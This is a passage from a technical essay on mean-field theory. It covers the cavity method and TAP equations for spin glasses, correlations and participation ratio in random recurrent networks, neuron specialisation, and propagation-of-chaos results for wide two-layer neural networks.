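It is 0 if every unit is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and 1 if every unit is frozen. It is also the expected overlap between two independent samples from the same system, where the overlap is the average of $\sigma_i\sigma_i'$ over the units.

Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro (1986), in *SK Model*, introduced the cavity method for this model. Del Ferraro, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Cavity Method*, give the full derivation in notes from a lecture by Mézard. It begins with a system of $N$ units from which we have left out one more, unit 0. The field that the others exert at the empty place is

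$$h = \sum_j J_{0j}\,\sigma_j.$$

This is a sum of many small terms, so it ought to be approximately normal. Advani and colleagues explain why the argument fails if unit 0 is present. When $\sigma_0 = +1$, it pushes each $\sigma_j$ towards the sign of $J_{0j}$, which makes every term in the sum a little more positive. When $\sigma_0 = -1$, it makes them all more negative. With unit 0 absent, the other units can't depend on its couplings. (In a trained network, the equivalent step is to remove a neuron before training, not after.)

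The variance of the field is

$$\sum_{i,j} J_{0i}J_{0j}\big(\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle - \langle\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_j\rangle\big).$$

The $N$ terms with $i = j$ add up to about $1 - q$, because the variance of a single unit is $1 - \langle\sigma_i\rangle^2$. We can neglect the remaining terms, which number about $N^2$, only if the units depend on each other weakly. We assume that with unit 0 removed, a typical pair of the others has a covariance of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which makes each remaining term of order $N^{-3/2}$. These terms have random signs because $J_{0i}$ and $J_{0j}$ are independent of the covariance they multiply, so their sum is only of order $N \times N^{-3/2} = 1/\sqrt{N}$.

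Advani and colleagues call this "a strong assumption". It also has to cover more than pairs if the whole distribution of the field is to be normal. Opper and Winther, in *Tractable approximations for probabilistic models*, state it as the requirement that all the field's cumulants beyond the second vanish. (Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape, and in a normal distribution only the mean and variance can differ from zero.)

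### Putting the unit back

Let $\bar h$ be the mean of the field before we restore unit 0. The unit and its field then have the joint distribution

$$P(\sigma_0, h) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-\bar h)^2}{2(1-q)} + \sigma_0(\beta h + b)\right).$$

Integrating over $h$ leaves a simple result:

$$\langle\sigma_0\rangle = \tanh(\beta\bar h + b)$$

The variance of the field cancels because it multiplies the probabilities of $\sigma_0 = +1$ and $\sigma_0 = -1$ by the same factor. Thousands of interacting units therefore affect unit 0 only through one number, $\bar h$.

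But $\bar h$ belongs to the system without unit 0. In the complete system, the field is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred at $\bar h + \beta(1-q)$ when $\sigma_0 = +1$ and the other at $\bar h - \beta(1-q)$ when $\sigma_0 = -1$. Its mean is therefore $\bar h + \beta(1-q)\langle\sigma_0\rangle$. If we want to use the units' means in the complete system, we have to subtract the extra piece:

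$$\langle\sigma_0\rangle = \tanh\!\left(b + \beta\sum_j J_{0j}\langle\sigma_j\rangle - \beta^2(1-q)\langle\sigma_0\rangle\right)$$

This is the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equation, and its last term is the Onsager reaction term. *The Many Faces of Mean Field Theory* (Praturu, 2026) derives the term by following a unit's influence on other units and back to itself. Restoring unit 0 changes the field at unit $j$ by about $J_{0j}\langle\sigma_0\rangle$. This shifts the mean of unit $j$ by $\beta(1-\langle\sigma_j\rangle^2)$ times that amount, which in turn changes the field at unit 0 through the same coupling. The coupling therefore enters as $J_{0j}^2$, which is always positive, so the contributions of different units don't cancel.

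*Against temperature chaos in naive Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations* explains that the size of the couplings determines whether the round trips matter. In the SK model, $J_{0j}^2$ is about $1/N$, so $N$ round trips add up to an effect that doesn't shrink as the system grows. In the Curie–Weiss model, each coupling is of order $1/N$ and its square is of order $1/N^2$, so the total vanishes in a large system.

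The correct reaction term also depends on how the couplings are related to one another. Opper and Winther note that the SK and Hopfield models need different terms, and they developed a method that calculates the term from the actual couplings. They tested it on a small Bayesian network that learned to tell mines from rocks in 104 sonar recordings, leaving out a training example instead of a neuron. From the solution for the complete data, the method predicted that the network would misclassify 33 examples if each were left out in turn. Solving the equations again without each example also gave 33. The conventional term, which assumes independent input components, predicted 41, but solving the equations again with that term also gave 33.

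### Closing the equation for q

There was nothing special about unit 0, so the same formula applies to every unit. For each one, $\bar h_i$ is a sum of random couplings multiplied by means that don't depend on those couplings. Across units, $\bar h_i$ is therefore approximately normal with mean zero and variance $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\langle\sigma_j\rangle^2$, which is $q$. Squaring the formula for the mean and averaging over units gives

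$$q = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt{q}\,z + b)\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. This step also assumes that the average over the units of one large system matches the average for a single unit over many draws of the couplings. Tsuchida and colleagues had to make a similar assumption about neurons and training runs.

We can solve the equation by repeated substitution. For $\beta = 0.4$ and $b = 0.5$, setting $q = 0$ on the right-hand side gives 0.214, substituting that gives 0.224, and further rounds barely change it. The mean of a typical unit then has magnitude about 0.47. Its reaction term is about 0.06, while the random part of the pull, $\beta\bar h_i$, is typically about 0.19, so ignoring the reaction would cause a substantial error.

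The parameter $q$ is a very short summary of the population of units. It determines the distribution of a unit's mean field over random draws of the couplings. For one fixed set of couplings, it doesn't determine which units lean up and which lean down. Specifying that requires a separate mean field $\bar h_i$ for each unit, or $N$ numbers in total. These numbers are fixed along with the couplings, so they don't make the units fluctuate together.

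### Why a consistent answer is not a proof

The derivation assumes that $N$ units are weakly dependent and uses this to find the behaviour of an added unit. It doesn't include a calculation of the covariance between two units, so it can't confirm the assumption. *Aspects of Statistical Physics in Computational Complexity* (2014) describes the rigorous cavity method as induction over $N$. The physical argument resembles the induction step from $N$ to $N+1$ units, but a proof must also show that the errors stay small as the steps accumulate.

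A solution to the self-consistency equation can also be wrong. In the Curie–Weiss model at $\beta = 1.5$, $m = 0$ is a solution even though the average is almost always near $\pm 0.86$. The equation for $q$ also has solutions at low temperatures, but Del Ferraro and colleagues note that they imply a negative entropy, which is impossible for units that take a finite number of values. At those temperatures the SK model has several states, and the covariances are no longer small.

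Mathematicians have filled the gap when the couplings are weak enough. According to *Spin glasses and Stein's method* (2007), the first rigorous proof of the TAP equations at high temperature came 26 years after the physics paper, and it didn't show that all $N$ equations hold at once. *Dynamical Approach to the TAP Equations for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2021) proves a version of the cavity equations for $\beta^2 < \ln 2$, or $\beta$ below about 0.83.

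*A contiguity approach to replica symmetric marginals* (Mordecki, Rahman and Sáenz, 2026) proves the missing step separately, before using the cavity argument. It shows that the overlap between two samples concentrates around $q$, with an expected squared error of order $1/N$. The proof uses a log-Sobolev inequality, a general tool for showing that a random quantity stays close to its mean, and in the convention used here it covers $\beta < 0.5$ with a non-zero push $b$. The paper then uses this result to show that the distribution of a single unit approaches the one the cavity method predicts. For the same range of $\beta$, *Aspects of Statistical Physics in Computational Complexity* gives a theorem that the joint distribution of any fixed number of units approaches a product distribution, with an expected squared error of order at most $1/N$.

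The assumed size of the covariances is also correct, at least at high temperature. *Spin Covariance Fluctuations in the SK Model at High Temperature* (2024) proves that $\sqrt{N}$ times the covariance of a pair has a limiting distribution. For $\beta = 0.4$, $b = 0.5$ and $N = 1{,}000$, its formula gives a typical covariance of about 0.008, eight times the covariance in our Curie–Weiss example. But the signs vary from pair to pair, so the covariances mostly cancel in a sum over all the units. To find where the assumption breaks down, physicists restore two units instead of one and calculate the covariance between them.

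## When does one summary fail to separate the parts?

The cavity argument for a single unit assumes that the other units are almost independent, that the system has one state, and that no single influence on a unit is large. Trained networks may violate any of these assumptions and may also contain neurons that aren't interchangeable.

### Weak correlations that add up

Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons receives 1,000 independent inputs of variance 1 through fixed random weights of variance 1/1,000. Across inputs, each pre-activation has a variance of about 1. The covariance of two pre-activations is a sum of 1,000 small products with random signs, so it is typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, which would be hard to detect in a single pair. But the layer has almost a million ordered pairs, and each squared covariance averages 1/1,000, so the squared covariances add up to about 999, nearly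 as much as the neurons' squared variances, which add up to about 1,000.

The participation ratio measures the combined effect. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the parts. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are the variances of the activity along $N$ perpendicular directions, and

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}.$$

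If the activity varies equally in $D$ directions and not at all in the others, the participation ratio is $D$. For parts with variance 1 and mean squared covariance $c^2$, it equals $N/(1 + (N-1)c^2)$. The ratio is $N$ if the parts are uncorrelated, but falls to about $N/2$, or 500 in our layer, if the mean squared covariance is $1/N$.

A short summary can't fix this. The largest eigenvalue in the example is about 4, so the ten strongest directions contribute at most 160 to the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is about 2,000. Even if we knew the activity along all ten, the participation ratio of the remaining activity would be about 500. The neurons' average activity doesn't reveal the problem either, because covariances with random signs nearly cancel in its variance.

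In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another, so correlations also help to sustain themselves. Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2023) calculated the size of these correlations with a two-site cavity method in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*. Their main example has $N$ units with hyperbolic tangent activations and fixed random couplings of variance $g^2/N$. When $g$ is above 1, the network produces chaotic activity without input. The covariances are averages over time in one network, so the randomness here is closer to input randomness than to seed randomness.

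We add two units to the network and at first prevent them from influencing the original $N$. Each new unit receives a sum of the original units' activity through its own random couplings. The two sums are close to normally distributed, with a covariance of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ because they draw on the same units. We then let the new units act on the rest of the network, which they disturb slightly, and the disturbance feeds back to both of them. The covariance of the pair now has three sources: their shared input, any direct connection between them, and signals that travel from one to the other through the rest of the network. All three are of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so we can't neglect any of them.

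Self-consistency completes the calculation. The two new units are statistically the same as any other pair, so their mean squared covariance must equal the one we assumed for the rest of the network. If $v$ is the variance of a unit and $\psi$ is $N$ times the mean squared covariance, the solution for $\psi$ gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{N} = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + \psi}.$$

Clark and colleagues found that the participation ratio, as a fraction of the number of units, rises with $g$ but never passes 12.6% for activations or 6.0% for pre-activations. Simulations of 2,500 units matched these results. In a network of 1,000 units, the activations have a participation ratio of at most 126, which corresponds to a typical pairwise correlation of at least 0.08. The ordinary single-unit theory, which treats the network as $N$ separate processes, still correctly predicts how each unit fluctuates, so its success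 with single units is little evidence about the activity of the whole network.

Some structure in the couplings has no effect on single units. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) builds coupling matrices from many simple patterns of different strengths. The effective rank measures the number of strong patterns as a fraction of $N$. Lowering it reduces the participation ratio without changing the fluctuations of a single neuron. Near the onset of chaos, an effective rank of 0.1 gives one eleventh of the participation ratio of independent couplings. This matters for trained networks because training on tasks with low-dimensional structure tends to produce low-rank couplings.

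*Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Clark, 2026) derived the covariance of every pair of units, which the earlier theory had only described on average. The derivation splits each unit's activity into a linear response to its own input and a remainder. The remainders of two different units have a covariance of order $1/N$, so the squares of these covariances, summed over all pairs, add up to a constant instead of growing with $N$. The remainders behave like independent noise, so the nonlinear network has approximately the same covariance matrix as a linear network with the same couplings and independent noise at each unit, as Shen and Hu had conjectured.

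Once we subtract each unit's response to its own input, what remains is nearly independent across units. But this requires a separate number for every unit at every moment, which is not a short summary. The single-unit theory gives the strength of the response and of the noise, while the full table of couplings determines which pairs of units covary.

These weak correlations contain enough information to recover individual connections. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, show that a direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons, while two-step paths produce slower ones. They simulated 1,000 neurons, recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours of simulated time, and reconstructed direct connections without observing the other 800. If the neurons had been exactly independent given a few global averages, they would have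 had no remaining correlations from which to recover connections. But all these calculations assume largely random couplings, so they don't establish how large the effect is in a trained network.

To detect the problem, we can measure the covariances that remain once the summary is known, square them, and multiply their mean by $N$. If the result stays roughly constant when we repeat the experiment with wider networks, the remaining dependence grows in proportion to the network's width. The test requires many more samples than neurons. With 1,000 samples, even 1,000 independent neurons would have measured covariances of about 0.03 by chance, and the participation ratio would again be near 500.

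### Several states

A strong correlation can be much easier to account for. In the Curie–Weiss model at $\beta = 1.5$, the average of the units is near $+0.86$ half of the time and near $-0.86$ the other half, which is why pairs have a covariance of about 0.74. The participation ratio is about 1.8 however many units there are. But one bit of information, which of the two states the system is in, removes almost all the dependence and reduces the covariance of a pair to about 0.0002 for 1,000 units.

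A summary that averages over both states can mislead. The overall mean is zero, and a theory built on that value would treat the units as independent coin flips. A histogram of the units' average would show the mistake, because it has two peaks. In a neural network, the states could be different kinds of solution found by different training runs, as in the ergodic problem.

Adding the state to the summary takes few bits when there are few states. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) describes the states of the Hopfield network, which settles near one of its stored patterns when the temperature is low and the patterns are few. Ten patterns and their mirror images make twenty states, so naming one takes about 4.3 bits.

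In other systems, the states have the same simple averages, so no histogram of a known quantity will separate them. Physicists then measure the overlap between two replicas, which are independent samples from the same system with the same couplings. If the system has one state, every pair of replicas has almost the same overlap, and the replicas are interchangeable, which is called replica symmetry. If there are many states, two replicas in the same state overlap more than two in different states, and physicists say that replica symmetry is broken.

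In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperature, the overlap takes a range of values even in a very large system. The single number $q$ can't describe the population there, so the theory needs the entire distribution of overlaps. A few states can still hold much of the probability, so a label for the state may be short, but using it requires a separate list of $N$ mean values for each state.

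If the number of important states grows exponentially with $N$, a summary that labels the state grows in proportion to $N$. Naming one of $e^{0.01N}$ equally likely states takes $0.01N$ nats, which is 10 nats for 1,000 parts and 10,000 nats for a million.

The binary perceptron is an extreme example. It is a single neuron with $N$ weights of $+1$ or $-1$ that must classify a set of random patterns correctly. The parts here are the weights. Gabrié and colleagues report that solutions exist for up to about $0.83N$ patterns. For 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, the average number of solutions is $2^{500}$, because each of the $2^{1000}$ settings has a one in $2^{500}$ chance of fitting every pattern. The typical number is lower but still exponential in $N$. A typical solution has no other solution close to it, so each one is in effect a state of its own, and specifying the state means listing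 all the weights.

Trained networks need not be equally hard to summarise. In the binary perceptron, efficient learning algorithms find rare regions where many solutions lie close together, rather than the isolated solutions. Gabrié and colleagues also note that replica symmetry is correct in an ideal Bayesian setting, where the learner knows the statistical process that generated the data. To check a trained network, we have to compare samples that the training procedure produces. Two networks can look different only because their neurons are in a different order, so overlaps between neurons must be compared with care.

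### Strong local connections

The cavity method replaces thousands of weak influences with a normal distribution. This doesn't work when only a few strong influences act on a unit. In the two-dimensional Ising model, for example, each atom has four neighbours on the grid, and their influence doesn't shrink as the grid grows.

At $\beta = 0.4$, the grid is slightly too hot for the atoms to align as a whole, so the average over a very large grid is almost exactly zero. Knowing that average doesn't help predict any particular atom. Yet in Onsager's exact solution, neighbouring atoms have a correlation of about 0.55, which stays the same however large the grid gets. The correlations fade over a distance of about six atoms, so atoms far apart are nearly independent.

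A local summary works much better. An atom is exactly independent of all the others given its four neighbours. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, the atoms on black squares interact only with atoms on white squares. They are therefore independent of one another once we know every atom on a white square, but this summary contains half the system.

The participation ratio can't distinguish this problem from the accumulation of weak correlations, because both reduce it to a fraction of $N$. To tell them apart, we have to look at the covariances of individual pairs. In the Ising example, an atom's four neighbours alone contribute about 1.2 to its sum of squared covariances, whereas in a dense random network a total of that size would be spread over hundreds or thousands of partners. So a few pairs with large covariances that don't shrink as the system grows are evidence of strong local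 coupling.

Neural networks have similar structure when connections are sparse or a few weights are much larger than the rest. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, are an intermediate case. A neuron may take input from a window of 3 by 3 positions, and its neighbour's window shares six of those nine. If each position has 64 channels, the neuron still adds up 576 inputs, so a normal approximation to their sum may be good. But an average over the whole image won't account for the inputs that neighbouring neurons share. The summary would need separate values for different parts of the image.

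### Specialised neurons

A single summary can also fail when a few neurons perform most of the computation, because a theory based on averages over a layer may leave those neurons out. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) proposes a simple way to predict when this happens in Bayesian networks.

The analysis considers three patterns of learning. Neurons can remain as they would be in a random network. They can keep a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero but vary more strongly along a useful feature, in which case the layer is still a population of similar neurons. Or some of them can specialise, with their pre-activations settling around a non-zero multiple of the feature. The less likely a random network would be to match the target function through a given pattern, the more training examples the network needs to learn that way. The most likely pattern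 should be the one that appears.

In one of their examples, the target is the cubic function $u^3 - 3u$, where $u$ is the position of the input along one of $d$ directions. The network has three layers of weights, and its second hidden layer has $N$ neurons. If no neuron learns the feature $u$, the cost is of order $d^3$. Suppose instead that $M$ neurons in the second hidden layer specialise on $u$. Each costs about $d$, because a random neuron depends on all $d$ directions and $u$ is only one of them. The output must then get the target from a fraction $M/N$ of the layer, which costs about $N/M$. Ignoring constant factors, the total is

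$$Md + \frac{N}{M}.$$

Increasing the number $M$ of specialised neurons makes the second term smaller and the first larger. The total is lowest at $M = \sqrt{N/d}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{Nd}$. With 100 input dimensions and 10,000 neurons, about ten neurons should specialise. The total is then about 2,000, compared with 1,000,000 if none do.

Specialisation is the favoured pattern as long as $N$ is well below $d^5$. For 100 input dimensions, this threshold is ten billion neurons. The usual infinite-width argument holds $d$ fixed and lets $N$ grow without limit, so $N$ eventually passes the threshold and the argument predicts that no neuron specialises. That prediction may be right in the limit but wrong for any network that someone could train. This calculation uses the standard scaling of the weights. Under other scalings, neurons can learn features even at infinite width.

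These specialised neurons also barely affect most averages over the layer, although the network relies on them to produce its output. Ten neurons make up 0.1% of a layer of 10,000, and the share falls as the layer grows because the number of specialised neurons increases only as $\sqrt{N}$.

Independent sampling causes a further error. Suppose that every training run produces exactly ten specialised neurons in random positions. Small groups of neurons look independent, as they did in the urn example. But if we drew 10,000 neurons independently, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being specialised, the number of specialised neurons would vary around ten with a standard deviation of about 3.2. An output proportional to that number would vary by about 30% from one draw to the next.

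Rubin and colleagues present their method as a heuristic that predicts how quantities scale, not their exact values. Their experiments support several of its predictions. In a network with one hidden layer that learned the same kind of cubic target, the number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$. In the deeper network, widening the first hidden layer moved the specialised neurons from the first hidden layer to the second, as the theory predicted. The activation function also matters. In a ReLU network that learned parity (whether the number of $-1$s among certain inputs is odd or even), the number of specialised neurons was limited and didn't grow with width.

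Competition during training helps to explain why so few neurons specialise. In the 512-neuron network described in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, a neuron that starts out slightly better aligned with the target receives larger updates, which improve its alignment further and leave the others less to learn from. The basic mean-field theory predicted roughly when learning would begin but greatly underestimated how much the network would improve. Adding a separate learned variance for the weights from each input coordinate largely corrected this, even though the theory still drew the neurons independently. So a longer summary can sometimes account for a few strong neurons, provided they have similar roles.

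The difficulty is greater when every neuron computes something different. Theorists study this with a teacher network, which generates the training answers, and a student network, which learns from them. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), each student neuron is equally correlated with every teacher neuron until there is enough data, when student neurons abruptly begin to match particular teacher neurons. If 1,000 student neurons each match a different one of 1,000 teacher neurons, recording the pairs takes about 8,500 bits.

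Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, followed this change during training, in networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension. Early in training, no student neuron resembled a particular teacher neuron, and the student's error could be predicted from two order parameters, which measure how well the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. Student neurons then began to specialise, each coming to resemble a particular teacher neuron. Zhou and colleagues could predict when this would begin, but they found no small set of equations that described the learning once it had. After each student neuron had a fixed teacher partner, they could again write equations for how well the pairs matched, but those equations take the list of partners as given.

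Even where specialisation gives the best solution, training may not reach it. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports that the error drops suddenly where the theory predicts specialisation, but the algorithms that found the specialised solution took time exponential in the input dimension. That theory assumes a limited training set, with roughly as many examples as the network has weights. Zhou and colleagues used a new example at every step and found that the time grew only as a power of the width. Specialisation can also be partial. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) finds that the neurons with the largest output weights specialise first, which reduces the error more than later specialisation does.

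We can look for specialised neurons by deleting them one at a time from a trained network and measuring how much the output changes. In a large population of similar neurons, each deletion should have a small effect, and the largest effect should shrink as the layer gets wider. If a few deletions change the output far more than the rest, that suggests specialisation. But if every neuron has a different function, no deletion will stand out, so we also need to check whether other neurons respond to inputs in the same way as the one we removed.

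## Do the neurons of a trained two-layer network become independent?

A two-layer network has two layers of weights and one hidden layer of neurons. Mathematicians have proved that small groups of these neurons become independent across training runs as the hidden layer gets wider. The proofs require the network's output to be an average over the neurons, and the early proofs are useful only for short training.

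### One neuron and the shared error

The network's output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s incoming weights, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight and $\varphi$ is the activation function. Training lowers the loss $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-y)^2]$, where $y$ is the correct answer for $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is

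$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)\,a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

The factor $1/N$ appears because each neuron supplies only $1/N$ of the output. If we choose units of training time that cancel it and make the steps very small, gradient descent becomes gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t(x)-y)\,a_i\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x\big], \qquad \frac{da_i}{dt} = -\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t(x)-y)\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\big].$$

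The other neurons enter these equations only through $f_t$. If we know the error $f_t(x)-y$ on every example at every moment, we can compute neuron $i$'s path from its own starting weights. Those starting weights are independent of every other neuron's, so the history of the shared error is a global summary. Some dependence remains at finite width because the neurons produced that history, each contributing a $1/N$ share.

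A toy network shows how large this dependence is. Suppose each neuron contributes a single number $\theta_i$, the output $f$ is the average of these numbers, and the target is a number $y$. Training changes every $\theta_i$ at the same rate, $d\theta_i/dt = y - f$, until the average equals $y$, so neuron $i$ ends at $\theta_i(0) + y - f(0)$. If the starting values have variance 1, two trained neurons have a covariance of $-1/N$, or $-0.001$ for 1,000 neurons.

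The negative correlations between neurons are too small to detect in an experiment on a few neurons, but together they cancel the sampling error of the whole layer. The trained average equals $y$ exactly in every run, whereas the average of 1,000 independent draws from the same distribution would typically differ from $y$ by about 0.03.

### Propagation of chaos

Propagation of chaos means that parts which start independent stay nearly independent as they interact ("chaos" here means independence). Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved it for two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example at each step. They train a network of $N$ neurons for $Nt$ steps. As $N$ grows with $k$ and $t$ fixed, the joint distribution of $k$ neurons' weights approaches that of $k$ independent draws from one distribution.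 They assume a smooth, bounded activation function, a fresh example at every step, independent starting weights, and that the data and starting weights rarely take extreme values. The theorem gives no rate, so we can't use it to work out how wide a network has to be.

This result is stronger than the one from symmetry. Exchangeability made a small group of neurons look like draws from an urn whose contents could differ from run to run. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that the contents become the same in every run and follow an equation that doesn't contain $N$. The shared error becomes the same in every run too. A complete record of it may be very long, but in a wide enough network it carries almost no information about which run took place. This also removes the ergodic problem for any fixed training time, as long as every run draws its starting weights from the same distribution.

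Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and plotted histograms of the outgoing weights. The histograms for networks with 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons were nearly identical. Because these were separate training runs, the agreement is some evidence that the distribution of the neurons' weights converges as networks get wider. But the histograms show only the outgoing weights, and each neuron also had 784 incoming ones.

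Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a similar limit with a rate. Their activation function and labels are bounded, and the forces on the neurons change smoothly with the weights. If each neuron has $D$ parameters and the step size is $\varepsilon$, then up to time $T$ the network's loss differs from the infinite-width prediction by at most

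$$C e^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/N,\,\varepsilon)}\,\Big(\sqrt{D+\ln(N/\varepsilon)}+z\Big)$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. The same bound holds for the average over neurons of any bounded function that doesn't vary too steeply. For short training, the network needs many more neurons than each neuron has parameters.

In one test of the mean-field theory, a network of 800 neurons had to separate two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. Because the problem looks the same from every direction, the theory reduces to an equation for the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Its solution closely matched the histogram of those lengths in the trained network. With a different activation function, two runs whose starting weights had different spreads ended at very different losses, and the equation tracked both. Neurons can therefore follow the mean-field prediction closely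 even in a network that has learned badly.

*Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2019) removed $D$ from the width requirement. If the outgoing weights stay fixed, the error due to finite width is about $e^{KT}\sqrt{\ln N/N}$. If they are trained too, the factor $e^{KT}$ becomes $e^{KT^3}$.

### Why the early bounds grow exponentially

The standard proof gives each neuron an imaginary twin that has the same starting weights but is updated using the error of the infinitely wide network. That error is the same in every run, so the twins are exactly independent, and we only have to show that each real neuron stays close to its twin.

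Two effects separate them. The real network's error differs from the ideal one by about $1/\sqrt N$ because it has finitely many neurons. And once a gap exists, the neuron and its twin feel different forces, which can widen the gap at a rate of up to some constant $L$ times its size. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap, then

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} \le L\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta(t) \le \frac{e^{Lt}-1}{L\sqrt N}.$$

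This is Grönwall's inequality. With $L = 1$ and a million neurons, it guarantees a gap below 0.15 at $t = 5$, but the bound exceeds 1 by $t = 7$. Keeping the bound below 0.1 until $t = 10$ would require almost 50 billion neurons.

The bound assumes that every gap always grows at the fastest possible rate. In the toy network, however, if the starting values average zero across runs, no neuron ever moves further from its twin than the initial sampling error, which is about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. But Mei, Montanari and Nguyen didn't expect to improve the exponential in general, because their assumptions allow unstable training, in which small differences do grow exponentially.

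Many problems need long training. A standard example is learning a target that depends on only one direction in the $d$-dimensional input space. At first, every neuron is almost perpendicular to that direction and receives almost no signal, and the time needed to leave this state can grow as a power of $d$. A bound that grows exponentially with training time then stays small only if the width is exponential in a power of $d$.

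Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, follow the gap of each neuron separately:

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt} \approx D_i\Delta_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j H_{ij}\Delta_j + \text{sampling error}.$$

$D_i$ describes how the force on a neuron changes with its own position, and it can make a gap grow. The matrices $H_{ij}$ describe how the other neurons' gaps alter the shared error. This second term usually helps keep the gaps small, because when many neurons drift the same way, the output changes and the resulting error pushes them back. It can also make gaps grow, since a gap in one neuron may spread to another that then amplifies it.

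The first term is less of a problem than the bound from Grönwall's inequality implies. Suppose a neuron's alignment $\alpha$ with the right direction obeys $d\alpha/dt = \alpha^3$ and starts at 0.1, a typical value for 100 input dimensions. It takes about 50 units of time to reach 1. In one dimension, a small initial gap in $\alpha$ grows by the ratio of the final speed to the initial speed, which is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$. Grönwall's inequality uses the fastest growth rate, 3, for the whole period, so it allows growth by a factor of more than $10^{64}$.

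Glasgow and colleagues use a general version of this observation to prove that a width polynomial in $d$ and the training time is enough, under some restrictive conditions. A finite number of teacher neurons must generate the target, and student neurons close to a teacher neuron must be pulled towards it. Disturbing one neuron must also have little effect, on average, on those still far from any teacher neuron. The result covers the neurons' weights as well as the output. For their one-direction targets, they require a width of at least $d^{52}$, which is $10^{52}$ neurons for ten input dimensions. The result therefore shows that polynomial width is enough in principle, but gives little indication of the width at which independence sets in.

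### Training without a time limit

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, prove a bound that doesn't grow with training time. It applies when the loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ of the infinitely wide network falls faster than $1/t^2$. The growth term $D_i$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_t}$, because a small shared error exerts only a small force. If the integral of $\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_t}$ over all time is finite, so is the growth it can cause.

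If the loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-c}$, the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs is at most a polynomial in $d$ times $N^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$. The factor in $N$ is $1/\sqrt N$ for $c = 3$ and $1/N$ for $c \ge 6$. Glasgow and Bruna measured how fast the loss fell in several synthetic problems and found it fast enough in many of them when the target was smooth.

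But the bound concerns the output and may tell us little about the neurons. The last part of the proof relies on both networks having a low loss late in training that can't rise again, so both outputs are close to the target and therefore to each other. This would be true even if their neurons had nothing in common.

Glasgow and Bruna expect that the neurons may drift away from their twins. Some combinations of weight changes barely affect the output, so the shared error barely corrects drift in those directions. Suppose the gap $X$ in one such direction obeys $dX/dt = -\lambda X + \sqrt\lambda\,\epsilon$, with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Over a few million units of time, $X$ approaches $\epsilon/\sqrt\lambda = 10$, while its contribution to the squared output error, $\lambda X^2$, never exceeds 0.0001. The same sampling error affects all the neurons, so this drift could make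 them dependent. For very long training without noise, we have a general proof about the function the network computes but no equally general proof that its neurons are independent.

Noise helps. If we add independent random noise to every neuron at each step, along with a penalty on large weights, the neurons gradually forget their starting points. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen show that the infinitely wide network then approaches a single distribution of neurons, whatever distribution it started from:

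$$\rho(a,w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\rho(x)-y)\,a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(a^2+|w|^2\big)\Big\}\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight penalty, a larger $\beta$ means less noise, and $f_\rho$ is the output of a network whose neurons have the distribution $\rho$. This is a self-consistency condition like those for the magnet and for the Bayesian networks in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*. The summary in this case is the shared error.

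For noisy training, several groups have proved propagation of chaos with bounds that hold however long training runs. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) builds on these proofs and proposes merging several networks trained in parallel to get closer to the infinite-width limit. This should help because neurons from separately trained networks are independent by construction.

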